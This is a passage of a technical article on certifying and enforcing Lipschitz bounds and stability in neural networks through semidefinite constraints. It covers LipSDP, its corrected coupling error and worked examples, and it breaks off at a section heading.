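# Training neural networks under semidefinite constraints for robustness and stability

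## The training problem and the terms it needs

Training a neural network under semidefinite constraints means fitting it to data while keeping a certain matrix, computed from its weights, positive semidefinite. Being positive semidefinite is roughly the matrix counterpart of a number being zero or more. An engineer starts with a property the network should have, for instance that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output, and derives a matrix condition that provably implies it. Training then reduces the error while keeping that condition satisfied, so the proof also covers inputs nobody has tried.

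In its simplest, feedforward form, a neural network passes an input vector $x$ through a chain of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies what it receives by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a bias vector $b_i$, and applies to every entry an activation function $\phi$, a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by zero):

$$w^0 = x,\qquad w^{i} = \phi(W_{i-1}w^{i-1}+b_{i-1}),\quad i=1,\dots,l,\qquad f_\theta(x)=W_l w^l+b_l .$$

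The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$, step by step, to lower a loss $\mathcal L(f_\theta)$ that measures how badly the network fits the training examples. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, wrote the constrained version in general form:

$$\min_{\theta,\kappa}\ \mathcal L(f_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_j(\theta,\kappa)\succeq 0,\qquad j=1,\dots,q .$$

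Each matrix $M_j$ encodes one property. The auxiliary unknowns $\kappa$ are used only in the proof and do not affect the network's output. Any value of $\kappa$ that makes the inequality hold proves the property, so the optimiser can choose the value that restricts the weights least. If no value works, the network may still have the property, because these conditions are in general sufficient but not necessary.

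### Small perturbations and the Lipschitz constant

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, computed to make the network give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such perturbations for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Almost invisible changes to a set of correctly classified photographs made AlexNet, an image classifier, label them all "ostrich". Their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, show that testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced one network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly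 classified.

The Lipschitz constant describes the worst case directly. It is the smallest number $L$ such that, whatever the input $x$ and whatever the change $r$ made to it,

$$\|f_\theta(x+r)-f_\theta(x)\|\le L\,\|r\| ,$$

with $\|\cdot\|$ the ordinary Euclidean length. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and is a Lipschitz bound. Suppose a network has a bound of 10 and an attacker may change the input by a vector of length 0.1. The output vector then moves by at most 1, in whatever direction the attacker pushes, and if the score of the winning class leads every other score by more than $\sqrt2$ the classification cannot change (the difference of two entries of a vector is at most $\sqrt2$ times the vector's length).

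The exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute, so the strength of a guarantee depends on how tight an upper bound is available. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer by the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, then multiplied these bounds together. Their figures for AlexNet's eight weight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 790,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples. They noted that a small enough bound would do so, but that a large one does not show that such examples exist. Much of the interest in semidefinite methods comes from the fact that they give smaller bounds than this product.

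### Stability in networks with memory and in feedback loops

A recurrent network has a memory, the state $x_t$, which it updates at every time step from the previous state and a new input $u_t$. A small disturbance can therefore grow from step to step. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, define stability by comparing two runs of the same network. If both runs receive the same input sequence but start from different states, the gap between their outputs must shrink to zero. Contraction is the stronger requirement that the two trajectories converge exponentially. The older approach is to prove that the state returns to one known resting point. Comparing runs is better suited to a learned model, because the model will receive new input sequences, and each produces a trajectory that isn't known in advance.

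A stable network can still produce large changes in output from small changes in input. Revay and colleagues therefore also bound the incremental gain $\gamma$, which limits how far two output sequences can differ relative to the difference between their input sequences. When both runs start from the same state, $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound on the map from input sequences to output sequences.

A feedforward network can also become part of a system with memory. When it controls a machine, it takes the machine's state as input and outputs a command that changes that state. Engineers ask whether a desired resting point, such as an upright pendulum, is stable, meaning that trajectories that start nearby return to it. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a Lipschitz bound helps here too, since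 it limits the controller's gain, the factor by which it can amplify a signal. Often the proof covers only a region around the resting point. The method in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025), for example, guarantees local exponential stability, which doesn't cover a machine pushed far enough from that point.

### Matrix inequalities

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M\succeq0$, if $x^\top Mx$ is never negative, whatever the vector $x$. For a 2 by 2 matrix,

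$$M=\begin{bmatrix}a&b\\ b&c\end{bmatrix},\qquad x^\top Mx = a x_1^2+2b\,x_1x_2+c\,x_2^2 ,$$

and the condition comes down to $a\ge0$, $c\ge0$ and $ac\ge b^2$. With $a=c=2$ and $b=1$ the expression equals $x_1^2+x_2^2+(x_1+x_2)^2$, which is plainly never negative. Swap the numbers, so that $a=c=1$ and $b=2$, and the vector $(1,-1)$ gives $-2$, although every entry of the matrix is positive. The off-diagonal entries must not be too large for the diagonal ones. In the certificates for neural networks the weights typically sit off the diagonal, which is how a condition on a matrix comes to limit the weights. If $x^\top Mx$ is strictly positive for every nonzero $x$, the matrix is positive definite, written $M\succ0$.

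Take the simplest possible network, the linear map $f(x)=Wx$. It has Lipschitz bound $L$ exactly when $\|Wr\|^2\le L^2\|r\|^2$ for every $r$, which is the same as $L^2I-W^\top W\succeq0$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is already a matrix inequality, but an inconvenient one for training, because the unknown weights appear squared. The Schur complement removes the square. For a positive definite block $C$,

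$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B^\top\\ B&C\end{bmatrix}\succeq0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A-B^\top C^{-1}B\succeq0 .$$

(MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on semidefinite programming state the strict version for a matrix bordered by one vector and one number; for a 2 by 2 matrix it reproduces the test $ac>b^2$.) With $A=L^2I$, $B=W$ and $C=I$, the Lipschitz condition becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&W^\top\\ W&I\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

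a larger matrix in which $W$ appears only to the first power. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use the same step to bring the weights of a real network into a form that a solver can handle.

The result is a linear matrix inequality, or LMI. In general an LMI in unknown numbers $y_1,\dots,y_m$ reads

$$F(y)=F_0+y_1F_1+\dots+y_mF_m\succeq0 ,$$

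with fixed symmetric matrices $F_i$. If two choices of $y$ satisfy it, so does every point on the line between them. The feasible set is therefore convex, without the separate pockets in which an optimiser can get stuck. A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear function over such a set:

$$\min_y\ c^\top y\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(y)\succeq0 .$$

Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, stress that semidefinite programs (SDPs), although nonlinear, are convex and not much harder to solve than linear programs, which are common in planning and logistics. In the example above, minimising $L^2$ for a given $W$ is an SDP, and the smallest $L$ is the exact Lipschitz constant of the linear map.

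The easy case ends when unknowns multiply each other. A bilinear matrix inequality, or BMI, has the form

$$F_0+\sum_i y_iF_i+\sum_j z_jG_j+\sum_{i,j}y_iz_jH_{ij}\succeq0 .$$

A semidefinite constraint may not be convex when it contains a product of unknowns. For example, the $2\times2$ matrix with ones on the diagonal and $\lambda w$ off it is positive semidefinite when $|\lambda w|\le1$. The pairs $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ both satisfy this condition, but their midpoint, $(5.05,\,5.05)$, has a product of about 25.5 and does not. The feasible set is therefore not convex, and a solver is no longer guaranteed to find the best answer. If $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, the constraint only restricts $w$ to an interval, which is convex. Constrained training constantly faces this choice between fixing the unknowns of the proof and losing convexity, because those unknowns tend to multiply the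 weights.

### Penalties, constraints and checks on a finished network

The usual way to make a network satisfy a constraint is to add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network violates the constraint at the training points. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) notes that such penalties can work well in practice but do not generally guarantee that the constraint holds when the network is used, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed examples found by a known attack, has a related weakness. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) observes that it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The network looks more robust than it is where the attack is weak, so the optimiser tends to move towards parameters that weaken the attack. Several defences that had seemed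 to work failed against stronger attacks developed later.

A Wasserstein GAN trains one network to generate images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and its theory requires the second network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A popular training method penalises gradients of the wrong size at sampled points. In 2022, Pauli and colleagues compared this penalty with a semidefinite constraint. They computed Lipschitz bounds that averaged 1,234 for five networks trained with the penalty and about 1.4 for networks trained under the constraint. The full SDP was too large to solve, so they used a cruder calculation that overestimates the constant, which is why even the networks constrained to 1 had bounds above 1. The average of 1,234 therefore makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that the penalised networks exceed the limit, and the penalty gives no reason to assume that they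 satisfy it.

Some penalties still provide a proof. Raghunathan and colleagues added to the loss a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do, so training ends with a valid certificate, though its level depends on how far the optimiser has reduced the bound. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues tried both a penalty and a constraint on the Lipschitz bound $L$. They either added a multiple of $L^2$ to the loss and accepted the resulting bound, or fixed the bound beforehand and enforced it throughout training. The second method suits a designer who needs a particular bound for a stability proof of the surrounding system. Tightening the bound generally worsens the fit, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of zero ignores its input entirely.

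It is mathematically easier to compute a Lipschitz bound after training, as LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, does. The weights are then known, the only unknowns are the bound and the auxiliary quantities of the proof, and the inequality is linear in them. But the resulting bound may be far too large. When Pauli and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers in the ordinary way in 2022, the Lipschitz bounds averaged about 597, whereas they wanted 20. Lowering the bound requires changing the weights, and once the weights are also unknown, the inequality becomes bilinear unless the auxiliary quantities are fixed first.

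### A short history

*Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) traces the use of matrix inequalities in the study of stability to about 1890. Lyapunov showed then that every solution of the linear differential equation $\dot x=Ax$ tends to zero if and only if some positive definite matrix $P$ makes $-(A^\top P+PA)$ positive definite. The quantity $x^\top Px$ then acts like an energy that keeps falling. In the 1940s Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied the idea to control systems with a nonlinear actuator, solving the inequalities by hand for systems of second or third order. In the early 1960s Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman found graphical tests that handled larger systems but did not extend usefully to systems with more than one nonlinearity, such as neural networks, which have one per neuron. In 1982 Pyatnitskii and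 Skorodinskii turned Lur'e's problem with several nonlinearities into a convex optimisation problem that a computer could solve, and in 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that made such computations fast.

Semidefinite bounds were first used to train neural networks in January 2018, when Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer together with its certificate. The network misclassified 4.2% of the MNIST test digits, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error above 35%. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave a tighter relaxation that applies to any ReLU network, including ones trained without it. LipSDP followed in 2019. In 2020, Revay and colleagues made matrix inequalities hard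 constraints during training to ensure the stability of recurrent networks, and Pauli and colleagues did the same to bound the Lipschitz constants of feedforward networks. More recently, Tang and colleagues have constrained the output instead of the weights, using a final layer that projects onto the solutions of a linear matrix inequality. Their method is for tasks in which the output is itself a controller or a stability certificate.

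## Turning a Lipschitz bound into a matrix inequality

For a linear map, the Lipschitz condition is already a matrix inequality. A neural network alternates linear maps with activation functions, and no matrix describes an activation function exactly. A technique from control theory replaces each activation function with an inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy. A Lipschitz bound proved for everything that satisfies these inequalities also holds for the network, because the network satisfies them.

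A small network from the 2020 paper by Pauli and colleagues will serve as the example throughout. It has one input, two hidden tanh neurons and one output, with

$$W_0=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad b_0=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad b_1=-0.5 ,$$

which works out to $f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$. Between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ this curve stays within 0.0843 of the cosine. Its steepest slope is about 0.93, and that is its Lipschitz constant. Each of the two weight matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives 2, more than twice the true value.

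### The constraint on one neuron

If two inputs to a neuron differ by $\Delta v \neq 0$ and the corresponding outputs differ by $\Delta w$, then $\Delta w/\Delta v$ is the slope of the chord joining two points on the graph of the activation function $\varphi$. The function is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$ if every such chord has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For ReLU and tanh the limits are 0 and 1, and for the sigmoid they are 0 and 1/4.

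If the slope lies between the two limits, then $\Delta w-\alpha\Delta v$ and $\Delta w-\beta\Delta v$ cannot both be positive or both be negative. Their product is therefore never positive:

$$(\Delta w-\alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta w-\beta\,\Delta v)\le0 .$$

This is the neuron's quadratic constraint. It is called incremental because it compares two inputs instead of describing one. With the limits 0 and 1, it becomes $\Delta w^2\le\Delta v\,\Delta w$, so the output either stays the same or moves in the same direction as the input, and never by more than the input does.

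The product of the layers' norms uses only the second half of that statement, $|\Delta w|\le|\Delta v|$, which would also allow slopes down to $-1$. In the example, changing the input by $\Delta x$ changes both neurons' inputs by $-\Delta x$ and the output by $(s_1-s_2)\Delta x$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two chord slopes. If slopes could lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, $s_1-s_2$ could reach 2, which is the product bound. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, make the same point with $\sigma(\mu x)-\sigma(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. Ruling out negative slopes lowers the bound for that function from $\mu+\lambda$ to $\mu$.

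### Adding the constraints to the desired property

A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $n$ such constraints. Give neuron $i$ a weight $\lambda_i\ge0$, its multiplier, and add them all up. (A negative weight would reverse the inequality.) Stack the $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ of all neurons into two long vectors and put the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. Twice the weighted sum is then

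$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}
\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}2\alpha\beta\Lambda&-(\alpha+\beta)\Lambda\\-(\alpha+\beta)\Lambda&2\Lambda\end{bmatrix}}_{M_\Lambda}
\begin{bmatrix}\Delta v\\ \Delta w\end{bmatrix}\le0 .$$

The property that the engineer wants takes a similar form. In their 2022 paper, Pauli and colleagues consider any property of the kind

$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta f\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}
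\begin{bmatrix}Q&S\\S^\top&R\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta f\end{bmatrix}\ge0 ,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta f$ are the differences between two inputs of the network and between the corresponding outputs. The matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$ determine which property it is. With $Q=L^2I$, $S=0$ and $R=-I$ the expression is $L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta f\|^2$, so the property is a Lipschitz bound of $L$. With $Q=R=0$ and $S=I$ it would say that input and output never move in opposing directions.

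To combine the two expressions, write both in terms of the same vector $\xi$, which stacks $\Delta x$ on top of $\Delta w$. The network's own equations supply the rest. The first hidden layer receives $\Delta v^1=W_0\Delta x$, each later one receives $\Delta v^i=W_{i-1}\Delta w^{i-1}$, and the output changes by $\Delta f=W_l\Delta w^l$. The biases cancel, because both runs add the same ones. So there are matrices $T_f$ and $T_{NN}$, made up of weights, zeros and ones, such that $T_f\xi$ stacks $\Delta x$ and $\Delta f$, and $T_{NN}\xi$ stacks $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$. The certificate is the requirement that some nonnegative diagonal $\Lambda$ satisfies

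$$T_f^\top\begin{bmatrix}Q&S\\S^\top&R\end{bmatrix}T_f+T_{NN}^\top M_\Lambda T_{NN}\succeq0 .$$

The proof that this suffices takes three steps:

1. Choose any two inputs, let $\xi$ be the resulting vector of differences, and multiply the inequality by $\xi^\top$ on the left and $\xi$ on the right.
2. The result is that the property's expression plus the neurons' weighted sum is at least zero.
3. The weighted sum is never positive, since the activation functions are slope-restricted. The property's expression must therefore be at least zero on its own.

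The argument applies to any two inputs, so the property holds for every pair. Control engineers call this way of combining quadratic inequalities the S-procedure. Kuang and colleagues describe it as lossy because the argument does not work in reverse.

### The block-tridiagonal matrix

For a Lipschitz bound on a network with one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1, the certificate becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2I&-W_0^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W_0&2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

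The output weights $W_1$ appear squared, as the weights of the linear map did in the previous section, and the Schur complement removes the square in the same way, at the price of one more block row and column. With two hidden layers, the condition that Pauli and colleagues used for training in 2022 reads

$$\begin{bmatrix}
L^2I&-W_0^\top\Lambda_1&0&0\\
-\Lambda_1W_0&2\Lambda_1&-W_1^\top\Lambda_2&0\\
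0&-\Lambda_2W_1&2\Lambda_2&-W_2^\top\\
0&0&-W_2&I
\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Each further hidden layer $i$ adds a diagonal block $2\Lambda_i$, tied to the block before it by $-\Lambda_iW_{i-1}$ and its transpose.

Each layer feeds only the next one, so all blocks are zero except those on the diagonal and directly next to it. Fast training methods depend on this block-tridiagonal pattern. The weights now appear only to the first power, but most of them are still multiplied by a $\Lambda_i$, which causes the bilinearity mentioned in the previous section.

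For a finished network, minimising $L^2$ over $L^2$ and the multipliers is LipSDP, in its corrected form.

The step to a matrix without squares works only for $\alpha=0$. A positive lower slope limit adds terms such as $2\alpha\beta W_0^\top\Lambda W_0$, which make the constraint non-convex in the weights even when $\Lambda$ is fixed. In 2020, Pauli and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ to zero in training for every activation function. The bound remains valid because a function with slopes between 0.2 and 1 also has slopes between 0 and 1, but it is looser than necessary for such a function. For ReLU and tanh, the bound is unchanged because their lower slope limit is already zero.

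### The two-neuron example worked through

Give both neurons the same multiplier, $\Lambda=\lambda I$. The certificate for the example is then a $3\times3$ matrix,

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2&\lambda&\lambda\\ \lambda&2\lambda-1&1\\ \lambda&1&2\lambda-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

To see when it holds, write out the quadratic expression for a vector $(\Delta x,\Delta w_1,\Delta w_2)$ and use the sum $s=\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2$ and the difference $d=\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2$:

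$$L^2\Delta x^2+2\lambda\,\Delta x\,s+\lambda s^2+(\lambda-1)d^2 .$$

The difference $d$ appears only in the last term, so $\lambda$ must be at least 1. The other terms form a $2\times2$ matrix with $L^2$ and $\lambda$ on the diagonal and $\lambda$ off the diagonal. The test from the previous section requires $L^2\lambda\ge\lambda^2$, or $L^2\ge\lambda$. The smallest bound is therefore $L=1$, reached at $\lambda=1$, where the expression becomes $(\Delta x+\Delta w_1+\Delta w_2)^2$, which is never negative.

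This bound of 1 is half the product bound. Separate multipliers for the two neurons could not lower it further, because the constraints allow a slope of 1 in one neuron and 0 in the other, and with those slopes the output changes by exactly as much as the input. The gap between 1 and the true Lipschitz constant of 0.93 comes from the biases.

### The error in the original LipSDP

The original LipSDP paper allowed more multipliers than the diagonal ones. Fazlyab and colleagues reasoned that all neurons share the same activation function, so one could also write a constraint for each pair of neurons $i$ and $j$:

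$$(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big[(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta w_i-\Delta w_j)\big]\ge0 .$$

These coupling constraints add terms $\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$ to $\Lambda$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The extra multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$ give more freedom to lower the bound, and the paper presented this version as its most accurate.

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues showed with the two-neuron network that it is wrong. Take the coupling term alone,

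$$\Lambda=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both neurons have the same input weight, so $\Lambda W_0=0$ and the off-diagonal blocks of the certificate vanish. The upper block is $L^2$. The lower block is $2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1$, which equals $\Lambda$ because $W_1^\top W_1=\Lambda$, and $\Lambda$ is positive semidefinite. The inequality therefore holds for every $L$, however small, and falsely implies that a function resembling a cosine is almost flat.

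In this case, the two neurons always receive the same change of input, so the coupling constraint reduces to $-(\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2)^2\ge0$ and would require both outputs to change equally. They don't, because the neurons' biases put them at different places on the tanh curve, one perhaps on the steep part and the other on the flat part. The faulty proof starts from the fact that, at any one moment, the input–output pairs of two neurons are points on the same curve, so the chord between them obeys the slope limits. It then applies this fact to changes, which is wrong because a neuron's change in output, as a function of its change in input, depends on where the neuron started. Two neurons that started in different places therefore follow two different curves.

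Pauli and colleagues also checked the coupling constraint directly for ReLU, using the stacked neuron inputs $(0,1)$ and $(-1.5,0)$. Here $\Delta v=(1.5,1)$ and $\Delta w=(0,1)$, so $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2=0.5$ and $\Delta w_1-\Delta w_2=-1$. In the paper's scaling, which doubles the expression above, the value is $2\cdot(-1)\cdot(0.5+1)=-3$. The paper prints $-2$, but the constraint fails either way because the value is negative.

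Keeping $\Lambda$ diagonal avoids the counterexamples, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) also states LipSDP with diagonal multipliers.

### One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

Two of the three variants that Fazlyab and colleagues proposed remain valid after the correction: LipSDP-Neuron, which has one multiplier per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer, which has one per layer. The third, LipSDP-Network, coupled all pairs of neurons and is invalid.

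Sharing multipliers saves time. For one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, the solver took 735 seconds with a multiplier per neuron and 473 seconds with a single shared multiplier. For very deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. The product is a valid bound because the pieces are applied in sequence, but each split makes it somewhat looser. Solving for a split network of 500 hidden layers, each with 100 neurons, took about twelve minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and under four with LipSDP-Layer.

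LipSDP-Layer takes less compute than LipSDP-Neuron, but its bound can change when a ReLU network's weights are rescaled. Halving all the weights and the bias leading into a ReLU neuron and doubling the weights leading out of it changes the norms of the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. Kuang and colleagues point out that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound for all these versions of a network because each neuron's multiplier can compensate for its scale. LipSDP-Layer can't do this because it doesn't have a separate multiplier for each neuron.

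This suggests a faster alternative, which is to search for the scales that minimise the product bound. For a three-layer ReLU network of width 100 trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues reduced the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by rescaling. ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer approximation of LipSDP whose bounds are reportedly almost as tight, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling alone therefore achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement over the plain product. In other networks, including some trained with an adaptive optimiser, they found almost no gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bound. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, no choice of scales brings the product below 2, and the whole improvement comes from ruling out negative slopes.

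### Activation functions that sort

Some networks designed for small Lipschitz constants use activation functions that sort or reflect groups of entries. MaxMin sorts two entries, returning the larger and then the smaller, and GroupSort sorts larger groups. A Householder activation either leaves a group unchanged or reflects it across a hyperplane. None of these functions shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, which helps training. But they don't act on each entry separately, so they are not slope-restricted and LipSDP does not apply directly.

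MaxMin can be written with ReLUs, since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and LipSDP applies to the rewritten version. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for MaxMin alone, the smallest $L^2$ LipSDP can prove this way is 2. This gives a Lipschitz bound of about 1.41, although MaxMin never increases a distance and its true constant is 1.

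They therefore derived new constraints from two facts about sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves their sum unchanged. For one group of entries a simplified version is

$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta v\|^2-\|\Delta w\|^2\big)+\gamma\big((\mathbf 1^\top\Delta v)^2-(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta w)^2\big)\ge0,\qquad\lambda\ge0 ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. The second bracket is always zero, so $\gamma$ may have either sign. The constraint then takes the place of $M_\Lambda$ in the certificate, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. With $\gamma=0$ and $\lambda=1$ it immediately gives the correct constant of 1 for MaxMin. For Householder activations there is a similar constraint based on the part of the vector that the reflection leaves unchanged.

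### Measured tightness

The exact Lipschitz constant is available only for small networks, so bounds for larger ones have to be compared with other values. Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than two earlier methods on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers. As a lower reference they used the norm of the product of all weight matrices, $\|W_l\cdots W_0\|$, which is the network's sensitivity if every neuron has slope 1. No certificate based on slopes between 0 and 1 can go below this value, but the network's true Lipschitz constant can, if its neurons never all reach slope 1 together. They also remarked that the tightest relaxation almost coincides with this reference, but that relaxation is the coupled version, whose bound may fall below the true constant, so its low value is not evidence that it is better.

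The 2024 comparison by Pauli and colleagues is more informative. They trained MaxMin networks on MNIST and compared the upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant with a lower bound, the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random inputs.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | Semidefinite bound, sorting constraints | Semidefinite bound, rewritten with ReLUs | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
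| 5 layers, 64 units | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536.04 | 24,271 | no result | 74,167 |

For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over orderings gave an upper bound of 22.02, and the semidefinite bound is within 3% of it. The results get worse with depth. At 18 layers, the semidefinite bound is a third of the product of the norms but 45 times the sampled value. Random sampling can easily miss the steepest point, so looseness in the bound explains only part of that factor, and how much it explains is unknown. The bound also depends heavily on the choice of constraint. In the column for rewritten networks, a semidefinite program with an unsuitable constraint did worse than multiplying the norms, except on some two-layer networks.

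### Where the certificate is loose

The derivation doesn't use the biases, so the bound must hold for every choice of them. If both hidden biases of the two-neuron network are equal, the two tanh terms cancel and the function is constant. Its Lipschitz constant is then zero, but the certificate still gives 1. If the biases are far apart, say $-10$ and 10, the steepest slope is almost 1, so no smaller bound would hold for all biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that this effect grows with width. For both ReLU and tanh, there are networks with $d$ hidden neurons whose true Lipschitz constant ranges from zero to a multiple of $d$ when only the biases change. Methods that ignore biases must allow for the worst case in each layer, and these overestimates can multiply over many layers.

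Neurons can also limit one another in ways that separate slope limits do not capture. Kuang and colleagues give the example $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$, $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always zero. But the constraints allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, so the certificate cannot give a bound below a million.

A further loss arises when the constraints are added up. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, found a constraint on pairs of ReLU neurons that is valid, unlike the coupling in the original LipSDP:

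$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+2\,\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\ge0 .$$

If the two inputs change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are nonnegative. If they change in opposite directions, $\Delta w_1\Delta w_2$ is at least $\Delta v_1\Delta v_2$, and the sum is at least $\Delta v_1^2+\Delta v_2^2$. This proof uses only the slope limits of the two neurons, so the separate constraints already imply the new one. However, no weighted sum of them reproduces it, and adding it explicitly can tighten the bound. On a simple academic example, they obtained a lower Lipschitz bound by using constraints beyond the usual slope restrictions. They also characterised all incremental quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies. Testing whether a matrix belongs to that set requires checking $4^n$ conditions for $n$ neurons, over a million for ten, so in practice one has to use a manageable subset.

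The bound is also global, so it covers inputs that will never occur, and the function may be steepest there. Within a limited region, each neuron receives a limited range of inputs, over which its slope often varies less. If the input of the two-neuron network stays between $-0.5$ and 0.5, the hidden neurons receive values between 0.5 and 1.5 in magnitude, where the slope of tanh lies between about 0.18 and 0.79. With these limits for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the certificate gives $L\approx0.61$, which is the exact Lipschitz constant on that interval. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) developed a local version of LipSDP in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) uses separate slope limits for every neuron. A local bound does not apply outside its region, and in a large region the slope limits move back towards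 0 and 1.

The certificate measures changes by their Euclidean length, whereas many attacks limit the change to each pixel. If no pixel of an image with $n_0$ pixels changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the change has a length of at most $\sqrt{n_0}\,\varepsilon$, so converting the bound to per-pixel changes multiplies it by $\sqrt{n_0}$, or 28 for MNIST's 784 pixels. For the smallest network in the table, Pauli and colleagues obtained a converted bound of 632.5 for a single output score. A semidefinite program formulated directly for per-pixel changes gave 202.8, and the exhaustive search gave 153.2.

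## Training with a semidefinite program inside the loop

During training, the weights and the multipliers are both unknown, and the certificate multiplies them together. A network with a single hidden neuron, $f(x)=w_1\varphi(w_0x+b)$, is enough to show the consequences. With slopes between 0 and 1, its certificate is

$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2&-\lambda w_0&0\\-\lambda w_0&2\lambda&-w_1\\0&-w_1&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

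and two Schur complements turn this into

$$\frac{\lambda^2w_0^2}{L^2}+w_1^2\le2\lambda .$$

Some positive $\lambda$ satisfies the inequality exactly when $|w_0w_1|\le L$. For tanh and ReLU, this is also exactly when the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. However, the permitted weights do not form a convex set. For $L=1$, they include the pairs $(4,\,0.25)$ and $(0.25,\,4)$ but not their midpoint.

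A semidefinite solver needs a convex set. Researchers obtain one by fixing the multipliers, absorbing them into the weights, or rescaling the activation functions.

### Fixing or absorbing the multipliers

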